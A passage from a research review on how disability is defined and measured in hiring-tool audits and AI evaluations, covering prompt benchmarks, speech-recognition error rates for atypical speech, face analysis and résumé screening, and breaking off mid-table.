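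To obtain these rates, the auditor needs a validation sample, a random set of applicants whose outcomes are known and who also complete a fuller measure of disability. In *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios*, Burstyn and Luta (2025) call studies that check self-reports of night-shift work against employment records "rare and sorely needed". Few organizations hold a comparable record of disability, so a validation sample would usually mean asking applicants many more questions. The sample would also have to be fairly large, since a random 500 applicants in the example would include only about 54 disabled people whom the short question missed.

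### Reporting a range

An auditor without a validation sample can report the range of gaps that fit the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that if the available information predicts neither people's group nor their outcome perfectly, the data are consistent with a range of disparities. Better predictors narrow this range. Strong assumptions also narrow it, but they are often false and can mislead.

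In the audit that measured a ratio of 0.82, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.31 to 2.15 if the auditor knows the question's error rates and the true number of disabled applicants, but not how the misclassified people fared. The true ratio is 0.31 if the tool rejected all 1,075 disabled applicants whom the question missed and advanced all 150 nondisabled applicants whom the question counted as disabled. It is 2.15 if the tool did the reverse.

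If the auditor could establish that the missed people advanced at a rate between 25% and 40%, and that nondisabled applicants advanced at the same rate whichever group the question put them in, the range would shrink to between 0.69 and 0.90, which still includes values on both sides of the threshold. Under the same conditions, the tool's true ratio would reach 0.8 only if the missed people advanced at about 33% or more. Publishing the 33% figure beside the ratio would show readers what they have to assume for the tool to pass.

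In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) developed a similar approach for medical algorithms. The analyst chooses plausible levels of error in the group labels for each outcome and reports the range of results. They also proved a limit on how far off a group's figure can be. The limit holds if, for example, the labels err in the same direction for both outcomes. The hiring example meets this condition because the question undercounts disabled people among both successful and rejected applicants, but the limit is too loose to help. It allows the disabled group's selection rate to be off by 49 percentage points, because the question counts 15.75% of applicants as disabled when the true share is 25%.

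The method suits race estimates better than survey measures of disability because the overall size of each racial group is often nearly right. In their osteoporosis example, Wastvedt and colleagues also had good reason to think that the errors were unrelated to the outcome, since having an unusual surname for one's race should not affect bone density. Errors in disability data may be related to the outcome, because a condition mild enough for a survey question to miss may also cause less trouble with a hiring tool. Wastvedt and colleagues add that for very small groups, chance variation will probably matter more than errors in the labels.

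A small set of true labels can narrow the range considerably. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, give each person a probability of belonging to a group and then calculate the gap in two ways. The true gap lies between the two results if, for example, both of these conditions hold:

- Among disabled people, those whom the data identify as more likely to be disabled fare worse.
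- Among people whom the data identify as equally likely to be disabled, those who really are disabled fare worse.

Analysts can check the conditions on the people whose true group they know. In tests on voter data, the resulting ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

In the hiring example, the method works if the missed people advance at 40%. The two calculations then give gaps of 7.9 and 18.4 points, and the true gap of 9 points lies between them. If the missed people advance at 22%, they fare worse than the disabled people the question identified, which breaks the first condition. Both calculations then put disabled applicants slightly ahead, and the true gap lies far outside the range. A large enough sample with true labels would reveal the problem.

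### Which assumptions disability breaks

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) presents a method that uses surnames to estimate racial gaps. It assumes that people of the same race who live in the same place, and are alike in the other recorded ways, have similar outcomes whatever their surname. Disability research lacks an equivalent, which would be a trait that predicts disability but has no other connection with the outcome. The obvious candidates don't meet the second requirement. People who receive disability benefits tend to have more severe conditions, and a long gap in a résumé can put off an employer whatever caused it.

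Using probabilities of group membership instead of yes-or-no labels avoids some errors. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) simulates converting accurate probabilities into fixed labels. In the main simulation, the usual 95% confidence interval then contained the true value only 1% of the time. A larger sample doesn't help if the bias stays the same, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

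The four answers of the WG-SS could provide such probabilities. For each answer, an auditor could use a validation sample to estimate what share of the people who choose it are disabled according to a fuller measure. But Kurbucz assumes that once a person's true group is known, the probability doesn't help predict their outcome. This assumption would probably fail because the WG-SS answers measure severity. A disabled applicant who answers "cannot do at all" about seeing is likely to have more trouble with a video interview than one who answers "some difficulty".

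A count can also be wrong because some people have no label. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) used 19,998 voters who had reported their race to test tools that infer race from names. Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, left 75% of Black voters unlabeled but only 18% of Hispanic voters. Dropping the unlabeled voters would badly distort each group's share. In a disability audit, the unlabeled people would be those who chose "prefer not to answer", and applicants with the most reason to expect discrimination may be the most likely to choose it.

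Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compared several ways of making a model fairer and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels while the models were being adjusted changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels but a different random starting point, which also changed the data sampled, changed it in 54%. These results seem to offer only limited reassurance about a faulty disability question, because Tomar measured the gaps between groups with complete labels, which an auditor relying on that question would not have.

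Validation samples also need a true label, for which studies of race usually use people's own reports. The reference measures for disability disagree with one another, so a corrected gap describes only the people the auditor's chosen measure counts as disabled.

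## What do current AI evaluations count as disability?

Most evaluations of how language models treat disability are prompt tests with no disabled users. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) asked 21 models 234 ordinary questions, such as "How can parents support children's education at home?" It then asked nine more versions of every question, each mentioning a disability (for example, "children with vision impairments"), and compared the replies. The test represents disability only through the wording of these 2,106 versions.

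The researchers decide which of these questions mention a disability, so none can end up in the wrong group. The group's size doesn't reflect how common disability is, since 2,106 is just nine times 234. No cut-off can be applied either, because nobody has reported a level of difficulty. "Vision impairments" could mean trouble with small print or total blindness, and the model has no way to determine which.

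Evaluators can still use survey research to check which disabled people the prompts represent. They can list the conditions the prompts mention, how severe each one is and whether it comes and goes, then compare the list with survey findings. Current tests have large gaps in all three areas.

### DisaBench

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), which appeared in May 2026, is one of the more careful prompt tests. Its team at Microsoft held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people and used the results to define twelve kinds of harm, including dangerous advice, stereotyping and pity. The team then wrote 175 prompts, each combining a kind of harm, one of seven areas of life and one of five disability areas: mobility, mental health, vision, hearing and speech, and neurodiversity and learning.

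DisaBench covers work, education, healthcare, independent living, social and community life, civic participation, and legal and financial matters, which are areas of life drawn from the ICF's chapters on activities and participation. It is wider in scope than the many tests that cover only hiring, such as *ABLEIST* (2025) and *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026). But the ICF chapters help to choose only the situations, not which disabled people appear in them.

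Of the 175 prompts, 81 are ordinary requests, such as asking how a blind person can cook an egg. A model could do harm by telling the person to touch the hot pan. The other 94 try to provoke a harmful reply, for example by asking for reasons people with visual impairments should not vote. The team sent every prompt to three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, and got 525 replies.

Raters judged 37.3% of the replies about vision harmful, compared with 30.0% for hearing and speech and 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. The gap between vision and neurodiversity appeared in all three models and in nine of the ten comparable kinds of harm. This gap does not show that models treat blind people worse than autistic people, because most of the prompts about the two groups differ in more than the disability. Only 26 of the 175 began as versions of a shared prompt with the disability changed.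 The vision prompts may have been riskier, as a question about a hot pan is. Many of the comparisons also rest on few replies, and newer models had overtaken all three by late 2026.

The annotators often disagreed about what was harmful. Two of the four judged each reply without knowing which model had written it, and they disagreed on 143 of the 525 replies. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31. In its simplified form, the index of inconsistency in the Census Bureau's test equals 100 × (1 − kappa), so a kappa of 0.31 corresponds to an index of 69, compared with 35.8 for the ACS-6. Different people judging a reply will agree less than a household answering the same questions twice, but the comparison shows that a prompt test still has a classification problem. The problem affects the outcome rather than the group, since the annotators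 agreed closely on which disability each prompt was about.

A fifth rater settled the disputes, calling 57 of the 143 replies harmful, for an overall harm rate of 23.6%. The rate would have been about 13% if none of the disputed replies had counted as harmful and 40% if all of them had. The fifth rater had no personal experience of disability and, according to Kim and colleagues, flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the prompt. The rate may therefore be higher than 23.6% by the annotators' standards.

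Agreement was lowest for pity, with a kappa of 0.09, and for erasure (ignoring a disability that matters to the answer), with 0.18. Kim and colleagues argue that disabled people really disagree about these harms, because the same instructions produced much better agreement about physical danger. This is plausible, but each figure comes from only about 30 replies, and kappa tends to be low when one of the two answers is rare. The team had no members who were deaf or hard of hearing, so the rate for hearing and speech relies on other people's judgment, like a survey answer from a proxy.

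### Which conditions the prompts mention

Three other 2026 studies show how the choice of disabilities varies. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, January 2026) reused the nine categories from AccessEval to test 15 models that can interpret images. Each model described 200 computer-generated pictures of people, then described them again after being told that the person "may have" a certain type of disability. In one example, a model described an office worker as withdrawn and tense when a mental health condition was added. The share of replies with such unsupported conclusions ranged from 3% for GPT-4o, which often declined to give a full description, to 94% for Gemma-3-4B. However, the prompt encourages some speculation, because the model is told to consider a condition that the picture does not show.

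*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models simplify their answers after a user mentions a disability. It compared five models' answers to 500 academic questions with and without each of 26 disclosures, for a total of 65,000 pairs of answers. Some disclosures were a single sentence, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." Others came in an earlier message, such as a question about screen reader settings. The average loss of technical content was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, ranging from 0.21 in medicine to 0.53 in physics.

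That average probably overstates the effect, because the scale counts lost content but not added content. Even two answers to the same question would differ somewhat and show a loss. The researchers generated only one answer per condition, so they could not measure how much loss comes from this ordinary variation, and averaging over thousands of pairs does not remove it. Their other evidence is more convincing. The reading level, which could have moved either way, fell by almost one school grade, and human raters preferred the answer without a disclosure in 82% of comparisons.

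*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, May 2026) asked three models to write social media posts as, for example, "a person with autism". It compared these with real Reddit posts by disabled people and found the models' posts far too cheerful.

| Evaluation | Disability categories | Invisible or fluctuating conditions with no category |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (DisaBench) | Vision; hearing and speech; mobility; neurodiversity and learning; mental health | Chronic illness, pain, fatigue |
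| Panda and colleagues (AccessEval) and Panda and colleagues (image descriptions) | Vision; hearing; speech; mobility; neurological; genetic and developmental; learning; sensory and cognitive; mental and behavioral | Chronic illness, pain, fatigue |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Visual; auditory; motor (use of the hands); mobility; cognitive; communication | Mental illness, chronic illness, pain, fatigue |
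| Bombieri and colleagues | "A disability"; autism; blindness; deafness; cerebral palsy; depression | Chronic illness, pain, fatigue, ADHD, bipolar disorder |

None of the five tests has a category for chronic illness. DisaBench mentions chronic fatigue, but as an example of a disability that a hostile prompt might dismiss as exaggerated. AccessEval's "neurological disorders" could include multiple sclerosis and epilepsy, but nothing in the general term prompts a model to account for what either condition involves.

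The 26 disclosures used by Upadhyay and colleagues include no mental illness, and the only chronic disease they name is ALS, a progressive nerve disease. These gaps could matter a great deal, since half the participants in the Kansas survey of disabled people had a mental or chronic illness as their main condition. The survey probably overrepresented both groups, but the gaps would be large even if the true share were much smaller.

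Such gaps arise partly because researchers often borrow their categories. The January audit took its list from AccessEval, and Bombieri and colleagues covered only disabilities that comparable studies had examined. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) used the seven categories that the recruitment website Prolific offers for finding disabled participants. Borrowing makes results easier to compare, but it also carries over any omissions from the original list.

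Smith and colleagues also found that 75% of their 110 disabled participants had more than one disability. Participants reported an average of 2.5 of the seven types. The prompt tests in the table generally mention one disability at a time, so they can't show how a model responds to a blind user who also has depression, or whether it gives a deaf user with dyslexia advice that relies on long captions.

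### Severity and change over time

The prompts also tend to describe severe disabilities or leave the severity out. All four of Upadhyay and colleagues' disclosures about hearing come from deaf users, and all three about mobility come from wheelchair users. In the Census Bureau's test, only about one in seven people with any difficulty hearing reported "a lot of difficulty" or more, so most people with hearing difficulties are unlike the users in these prompts. AccessEval's term "hearing impairments" could refer to any level of difficulty.

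An evaluator could use the WG-SS response options to vary severity by adding one of three sentences to the same question: "I have some difficulty hearing, even with my hearing aid", "I have a lot of difficulty hearing, even with my hearing aid", or "I cannot hear at all". If a model simplified its answers only when given the third sentence, a test that mentioned only deafness would exaggerate the problem for most people with hearing difficulties. The evaluator could also report results at two levels of severity, which would give cut-offs a limited role in prompt tests.

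None of the disclosures in the November study describes a difficulty that comes and goes. Someone with multiple sclerosis might tell a chatbot, "I can usually read long documents, but I can't concentrate today." A good reply would be shorter that day without treating the person as generally less able. An evaluator could test this by having the same user return a week later, say that the symptoms have eased, and ask a technical question. A model that still simplified its answer would be wrongly assuming that the user's difficulty hadn't changed, like a company that relies on one answer from sign-up.

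Questionnaire wording may sound unnatural in a prompt, and many people never name their condition to a chatbot. In one DisaBench prompt, a user who feels unsafe leaving home asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. The prompt is in the mental health category, but the user mentions no diagnosis and might answer no if asked whether they have a disability. Prompts like this can represent people whom both a disability question and a list of diagnoses would miss. They are harder to write for a template like AccessEval's, which needs a phrase that fits into hundreds of questions.

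Survey figures could also help evaluators weight their averages. DisaBench's overall harm rate of 23.6% depends on how many prompts its designers wrote about each disability and each kind of harm. An evaluator could give more weight to the more common disabilities, but would also need to know how often people in each group make each kind of request, which neither the WG-SS nor the ACS-6 measures.

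In AccessEval, a separate model graded the replies for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Depending on the model tested, between 23% and 57% of the replies to disability questions scored at least 5% lower than the reply to the matching neutral question. Panda, Agarwal and Patel used statistical tests to rule out chance, but the percentages count only the replies that got worse, so some of these drops are probably ordinary variation. The individual mistakes are clearer evidence. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, recommended Braille and screen readers for people with hearing impairments. These are aids for people with visual impairments, so the mistake is clear without a survey definition of disability.

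### Studies of real people

When an evaluation includes real people, researchers need a way to identify who is disabled. In *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (November 2026), Sesari, Mogos and colleagues searched software developers' public profiles on GitHub, a website for sharing code, for terms such as "deaf", "blind", "ADHD" and "disabled". They examined whether disabled developers' activity changed after December 18, 2024, when the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot became free for everyone, and included only developers who had been active both before and after that date.

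Keywords alone would have included many developers who had not disclosed a disability. The term "ADD", short for attention deficit disorder, matched 297 of these developers. The researchers checked 51 of those profiles. None referred to the disorder, and most contained leftover instructions such as "Add a bio". The researchers then dropped the term, added a search for visual impairments, and read the profiles of all 269 developers who matched. Only 199 disclosed a disability, so the revised search had a positive predictive value of 74%.

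The remaining 70 developers became the comparison group. Their profiles had matched a keyword for some other reason, such as a complaint that companies are "deaf and blind". The group also seems to include people who wrote something like "potentially ADHD", who are a poor choice for a nondisabled comparison group. Others may have a disability that they don't mention. Sesari and colleagues cite a survey that shows how common some of these conditions are, which the programming website Stack Overflow ran in 2022 with more than 70,000 developers.

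| Condition | Share of developers in the 2022 survey | Developers identified by name in the Copilot study |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration or memory disorder | 10.6% | 76 (ADHD) |
| Anxiety disorder | 10.3% | Not searched for |
| Mood or emotional disorder | 9.7% | Not searched for |
| Autism | 4.3% | 58 |
| Learning difference, such as dyslexia | 2.8% | 2 |
| Visual impairment | 1.7% | 20 |
| Hearing impairment | 0.9% | 13 |

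The figures for ADHD and autism both include 15 people who wrote "AuDHD", which means having both. Another 45 developers wrote only "disabled", and some of them may have conditions that the search did not cover. The search had no terms for anxiety or mood disorders, although each was more than twice as common in the survey as autism. It also had no terms for chronic illness and used only English words. Its terms for hearing covered every degree from "slight hearing loss" to "profound hearing loss", but all 13 people they identified called themselves "deaf". Researchers may therefore learn little about severity from public profiles, even when they search for it.

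The study found no significant difference between the groups in how their activity changed. Hidden disabilities in the comparison group may have contributed to this result, but probably not much. If a fifth of the 70 developers in that group were disabled, and everyone in the disabled group was in fact disabled, the measured gap would shrink by about a fifth, provided that disclosure was unrelated to how activity changed. The small groups and the lack of data on who used Copilot are bigger problems. The 199 developers in the disabled group may also differ from other disabled developers because they chose to disclose a disability on a page that employers can read.

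A few AI studies borrow survey questions. Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025), in *I Hadn't Thought About That*, gave a slightly reworded ACS-6 to 16 people who design or build humanlike AI, such as chatbots and robots. They used the questions to describe the participants, not to evaluate a system. The published table lists three participants as disabled: one blind, one deaf and one with an unspecified disability. It lists two others as neurodivergent but with no disability.

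Neither case is necessarily an error. An autistic person may have no serious difficulty with any of the six activities and may not consider autism a disability. But a chatbot could still misread how that person communicates, and a user test that relied on the ACS-6 alone could hide this problem by counting autistic users as nondisabled. Rizvi and colleagues recorded neurodivergence separately, as their subject required. The two cases show why a chatbot test should ask about neurodivergence directly, though they are too few to show how often the ACS-6 misses neurodivergent users.

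Other studies recruit people who identify as disabled, which leaves out those who have difficulties but don't call themselves disabled. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed disabled adults about using AI assistants. They invited regular users as well as people who had stopped using such tools or had cut back a lot. Companies could do the same in their own tests, since testing only current users leaves out anyone who gave up because the product did not work for them.

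### Why companies leave disability out

For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (2025), Moharana, Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on AI at a large software company. One safety analyst said the company's tests covered gender, race and religion, but that disability "was never a focus area". A researcher who had suggested including disability in test plans said other teams usually ignored the idea or crossed it off, sometimes citing a lack of resources.

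The company's review process made disability easy to overlook. Its accessibility guidelines, which covered features such as captions and screen readers, dealt mainly with traditional apps and websites. Its "responsible AI" guidelines, which covered issues including bias and stereotypes, had few examples involving disability. An image generator that draws disabled people as angry old men in wheelchairs might therefore pass the accessibility review and go unnoticed in the responsible AI review. Even when someone noticed a problem, teams argued about who should pay to fix it.

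Several of the interviews concerned missing data. One data scientist found that some recordings in a speech dataset were unintelligible, and a coworker said they most likely came from people with speech disabilities. The data scientist had no way to confirm this and no plan for handling the recordings, so they left them out. Leaving out such recordings can make a speech system look more accurate than it is, and an auditor who receives only the remaining data can't restore them.

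Recruiting disabled people for user tests was also difficult. One participant said that researchers had to justify including "niche" groups. Another, a manager, described a target of 10% disabled participants, or two people in a study of 20. In the Census Bureau's test, about one in nine of the people counted as disabled at the recommended cut-off had a communication disability. If two people were drawn at random from that group, the chance that at least one had a communication disability would be only about 21%.

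The company's three standard screening questions were too general for some projects. When an image model drew people with limb differences badly, the team wanted to consult people who use prosthetic limbs, but the screener did not ask about prosthetics. The team considered searching among the company's employees but could not find a suitable group.

Rizvi and colleagues heard similar explanations from the 16 developers they interviewed, six of whom cited their organization's priorities as a barrier to accessibility. One developer doubted that a model needed to be accessible because its users would be doctors and biologists, although people in those professions can be disabled too. Another said, "We weren't UI people; we were ML people," meaning that user interfaces were someone else's job.

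The 25 interviews come from a single company, and Moharana and colleagues recruited partly through its accessibility discussion groups. Twelve of the participants had worked on accessibility and seven were disabled, so they were probably more alert to these problems than most of their coworkers. Their accounts explain how disability gets left out of AI evaluations but can't show how often this happens across the industry.

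Better survey questions would solve only some of these problems. A more detailed screener could have helped the team looking for people with limb differences, but it would not have helped another team, which wanted to study how well the company's IT support served people who use assistive technology. That team spent so long getting approval to involve disabled participants that the company moved on to other priorities, and the study never took place.

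## Does difficulty with daily activities predict difficulty with an AI system?

Difficulty with a daily activity predicts difficulty with an AI system when the system requires that activity. A person who has a lot of difficulty seeing will also have difficulty with a chatbot that answers in charts without text descriptions. The six WG-SS questions predict difficulty less well when a system fails because of something they don't cover, such as the sound of a person's speech, the movement of their face or a gap in their résumé. An auditor therefore needs to know why a system fails before choosing a survey question.

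### How speech sounds to a recognizer

Speech recognizers turn speech into text for voice assistants, captions and some automated interviews. Researchers usually measure their mistakes with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) report that the error rate for typical speech is routinely below 5%. In September 2025, they tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings of eight speakers with dysarthria, which is slurred, slow or imprecise speech caused by a neurological condition, in this case cerebral palsy or ALS. Error rates ranged across services from 0.9% to 7.6% for mild dysarthria, 18% to 32% for moderate and 52% to 69% for severe. Newer models have since replaced several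 of these services. The averages also depend heavily on individuals because there were so few speakers. Among those classed as severe, one had an average error rate of 49% across the eight services and another had 78%.

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 systems on 11,218 recordings of 437 people. The best system had an error rate of 13.4% overall, but the rate was 7.3% for people with Parkinson's disease, 17.6% for ALS, 22.7% for Down syndrome and 33.3% for cerebral palsy. Clinicians had rated features of each recording, such as imprecise consonants. The next table groups the recordings by average rating.

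| Rated severity | Recordings | Word error rate of the best system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal range) | 2,519 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7% |
| 4 | 142 | 47.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6% |

If an auditor of this system set a high cut-off and counted only levels 3 to 5 as disabled, the group would include 14% of the recordings and, with every recording weighted equally, 39% of the total error. Level 2, which this cut-off excludes, would account for more than half of the error, because its error rate is well above that of level 1 and it has by far the most recordings.

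For people who stutter, the error rate also depends on what counts as the correct transcript. Suppose a man says "and I got I I got it", meaning "and I got it". A recognizer that writes down all seven words has an error rate of 0% if the correct transcript is what he said, but 75% if it is the four words he meant, because the recognizer added three extra words.

In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested 11 openly available speech recognizers on 3,430 recordings from interviews with people who stutter, scoring each against both the intended words and the words as spoken. The lowest error rate was 13.9% against the intended words and 17.2% against the words as spoken. The recognizer that did best on the words as spoken came fifth on the intended words, with an error rate of 27.4%. An auditor of a voice assistant should use the intended words, since the assistant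 has to carry out what the user meant, while a speech therapist looking for the sounds that cause trouble would want the repetitions included.

Stretched sounds caused the fewest errors, while repeated word fragments and repetitions of several syllables caused the most, so two people who stutter equally often could get very different results. The study had no fluent speakers for comparison, and the 5% figure for typical speech comes from benchmarks of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than an interview. Some of the errors are harmless, such as writing "20 percent" for "twenty percent".

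The evidence on deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers is thinner. *An Analysis of Personalized Speech Recognition System Development* (2023) cites earlier research in which word error rates for deaf and other atypical speech were up to 60% higher than for typical speech. In *EvolveCaptions* (2025), 12 deaf or hard-of-hearing people read scripts aloud to a recognizer, and its median error rate was initially 49.5%. After the researchers retrained it on about four and a half minutes of each person's speech, the median fell to 34.5%. The study used a very small model that could be retrained between readings, so its error rates are probably higher than those of leading systems. Recognition improved for all 12 speakers, which is more informative because it suggests that the model had been trained on too little speech like theirs.

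### Would the communication question find these speakers?

The closest WG-SS question asks about difficulty understanding others or being understood in one's usual language. None of these studies reports participants' answers to it, so the match is an inference.

The nearest evidence comes from Moure and colleagues, who compared the best system's errors on 3,738 of the recordings with clinicians' ratings of how intelligible the speech was. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both put the recordings in the same order. Speech that clinicians find hard to understand tends to be hard for the recognizer too, with many exceptions. The correlation might be higher in the general population, where most people are easy to understand. It might be lower for the WG-SS, because respondents judge themselves and choose from only four answers.

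Survey respondents also judge themselves by the listeners they usually have. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a Czech speaker whose recordings eight strangers tried to transcribe. They made 118 character errors for every 100 characters (extra characters count as errors). Four of the speaker's assistants did better, with 71 errors per 100, but they still struggled when they couldn't see the speaker or ask questions. Someone who talks mostly to family and assistants could report only some difficulty being understood and still find a voice assistant useless because, like a stranger on the telephone, it isn't familiar with their speech and can't see them.

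Some people who stutter may report no difficulty communicating because their listeners wait for them to finish. Others sound fluent because they avoid the words they expect to get stuck on. A speech recognizer could transcribe them well even if they find conversation exhausting and report a lot of difficulty communicating. But they could have trouble with a voice assistant that requires a fixed command, because they can't choose another word.

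The phrase "usual language" causes a different mismatch for deaf people who sign. A fluent signer may truthfully report no difficulty communicating in sign language, but a speech recognizer can't process signing. The hearing question would probably identify this person, but it doesn't reliably predict how deaf people sound when they speak. A woman who lost her hearing at 40 may have a lot of difficulty hearing and speak much as she always has. A man born hard of hearing may hear well with his hearing aid, report no difficulty, and have an accent that the recognizer transcribes incorrectly.

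Retraining a speech recognizer can also change which users it fails. Moure and colleagues retrained one model on dysarthric speech, and its error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7% overall and from 34.7% to 18.0% for people with cerebral palsy. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) also reports that retraining roughly halved errors, with the largest proportional reduction for the speakers who were hardest to understand. In *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), one recognizer did better on mildly impaired speech, and another, trained on impaired speech, did better on severe cases. Retraining wouldn't change a user's answer to the communication question, so an auditor can't assume that a link between that answer and errors in one version of a system will hold in the next.

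Telling a model about the disability doesn't help much either. When Moure and colleagues gave the same model a correct clinical description of each speaker before retraining it, its error rate rose from 13.9% to 18.9%. A description of a different speaker raised it to 19.0%, so the extra text seems to have increased errors whether or not it was accurate. A company could therefore make its speech recognizer less accurate by giving it users' answers to a disability question.

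For an audit of speech recognition, a short recording of each person's speech is a better measure than any of these questions. The auditor can play the same recordings to every version of the system and group speakers by the features that cause errors. The communication question is still useful for recruiting, because it should reach people with a range of speech disabilities without asking for a diagnosis. The auditor would have to include people who answer "some difficulty", because so much of the error in the dysarthria study came from milder cases.

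### Gaze, facial movement and aids

A video-interview tool that analyzes faces has to find the applicant's face, track its movements and compare them with the patterns it has learned. Some exam-monitoring software tracks where candidates look to detect cheating. A disability can interfere with any of these steps.

*Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes people for whom face analysis software might work poorly. The software may not find or correctly analyze the face of someone with Down syndrome or a cleft lip. A blind person may wear dark glasses or face away from the camera. Stroke, Parkinson's disease and Bell's palsy can all restrict facial movement, and an autistic person's expressions may not match those the software associates with an emotion. The paper presents these as hypotheses, so an auditor can use them to decide what to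 test, but not to estimate how often current systems fail.

The WG-SS question about seeing would identify many blind applicants. It would miss an applicant whose eyes point in different directions but who sees well with one of them, and a deaf applicant who keeps looking away from the camera to watch a sign language interpreter. The hearing question might identify the deaf applicant, but an auditor who used it would group that person with all other applicants who have difficulty hearing, most of whom have no interpreter.

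No WG-SS question asks about facial movement. An applicant with Bell's palsy, which weakens one side of the face, could truthfully report no difficulty with any of the six activities. An applicant with Parkinson's disease, which can reduce facial expression, might count as disabled because of difficulty walking. The audit would then include this applicant in the right overall group, but its results by domain could link low interview scores to difficulty walking. The company might respond by checking physical access to its building instead of how the system scores facial movement.

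Aids can also cause errors in camera systems. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI models failed to recognize white canes in images. Exam software that looks for forbidden objects might similarly fail to recognize a magnifier or a communication device and flag it. An auditor would therefore have to ask which aids people use.

Some AI systems fail when a person uses sign language. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) describes a woman whose livestream was banned after she raised her middle finger to sign the words "middle finger". Software that misreads signs affects people who sign, including hearing people, but not the many people with hearing loss who don't sign. Asking "Do you use sign language?" would identify the people affected more accurately than asking about difficulty hearing.

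Even a well-chosen trait can vary during the day. Guo and colleagues point out that medication can reduce or worsen a tremor, and that fatigue can make gestures harder to recognize as a session goes on. Researchers testing gesture controls with users should therefore record what time of day each person took part and how long they had been using the system.

### What a résumé reveals

A résumé-screening system processes only text. It can penalize an applicant for mentioning a disability, perhaps through an award or membership of a deaf students' society, or for a gap in employment caused by illness. The WG-SS doesn't measure whether a résumé contains either. A man who has recovered from cancer may have a two-year gap in his résumé but no difficulty with any activity, while a blind woman may have worked continuously and not mention her blindness.

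The way a person writes could also affect how well an AI system works for them. Guo and colleagues suggest that systems that infer personality from text may misjudge autistic people, and that spelling tools may not handle dyslexic spelling. If an employer feeds the results into a hiring system, an applicant could be disadvantaged without mentioning a disability. The question about remembering and concentrating might identify a few of these people, but it doesn't cover reading or writing.

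Evidence from other text software suggests that the type of disability a résumé mentions could matter. In the research that Wang and colleagues reviewed, text classifiers were more likely to label a statement as toxic if it mentioned disability, especially mental illness. A résumé screener performs a different task and may not react the same way, but these findings give an auditor a reason to cover several conditions in a prompt test.

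Employers can remove such mentions before screening. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Supporting employers to recruit disabled people and people with health conditions* (2026), a review for the UK government, describes removing identifying information as a promising way to reduce bias. It also recommends prompts that instruct an AI system to consider disabled applicants fairly. The review found only 15 studies of moderate or high quality on recruiting disabled people, and no evidence that these measures lead employers to hire more of them. Removing the name of a deaf students' society would also leave any employment gap visible.

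An audit can miss the effect of long employment gaps. Suppose a screening system advances 50% of applicants without a long gap and 20% of those with one, and treats disabled and nondisabled applicants with the same history identically. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 count as disabled under the WG-SS, and 30 of them have a long gap. Of the other 900, 90 have one.

| How the auditor groups applicants | Applicants | Advance | Impact ratio |
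|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled on the WG-SS | 100 | 41 (41%) | 0.87 |
| Not disabled on the WG-SS | 900 | 423 (47%) | 1 |
| Long gap in employment | 120 | 24 (20%) | 0.40 |
| No long gap | 880 | 440 (50%) | 1 |

The system passes the four-fifths threshold on disability, although disabled applicants are three times as likely to have the gap it penalizes. The 70 disabled applicants without a gap raise their group's average. Comparing applicants with and without a gap shows that the system penalizes gaps, but not that gaps are linked to disability, because three-quarters of those with a gap are not disabled on the WG-SS. Some will be parents who took time off, and others may have conditions that the questions miss. The auditor needs both comparisons to see that the rule disproportionately affects disabled people.

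### Where survey questions fit well

The survey questions work best when using a system requires the activity they ask about. For example, the question about seeing suits an app that presents its instructions only as images. It also suits apps that describe photographs for blind people. Guo and colleagues report that such software often makes more errors on pictures taken by blind people, which may be blurred or badly framed. Blind users also can't easily check the result, so they may have to trust an app that has misread the label on a medicine bottle. Wang and colleagues identify this inability to check a system's output as a harm specific to disability, and it also affects profoundly deaf people who rely on automatic captions.

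The question about walking is relevant to the software in self-driving cars, which Guo and colleagues warn may fail to recognize wheelchair users as pedestrians. But the recommended cut-off for walking misses many wheelchair users, so asking about wheelchair use would be simpler and more accurate.

| System | Cause of failure | Trait to measure | Nearest WG-SS question | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
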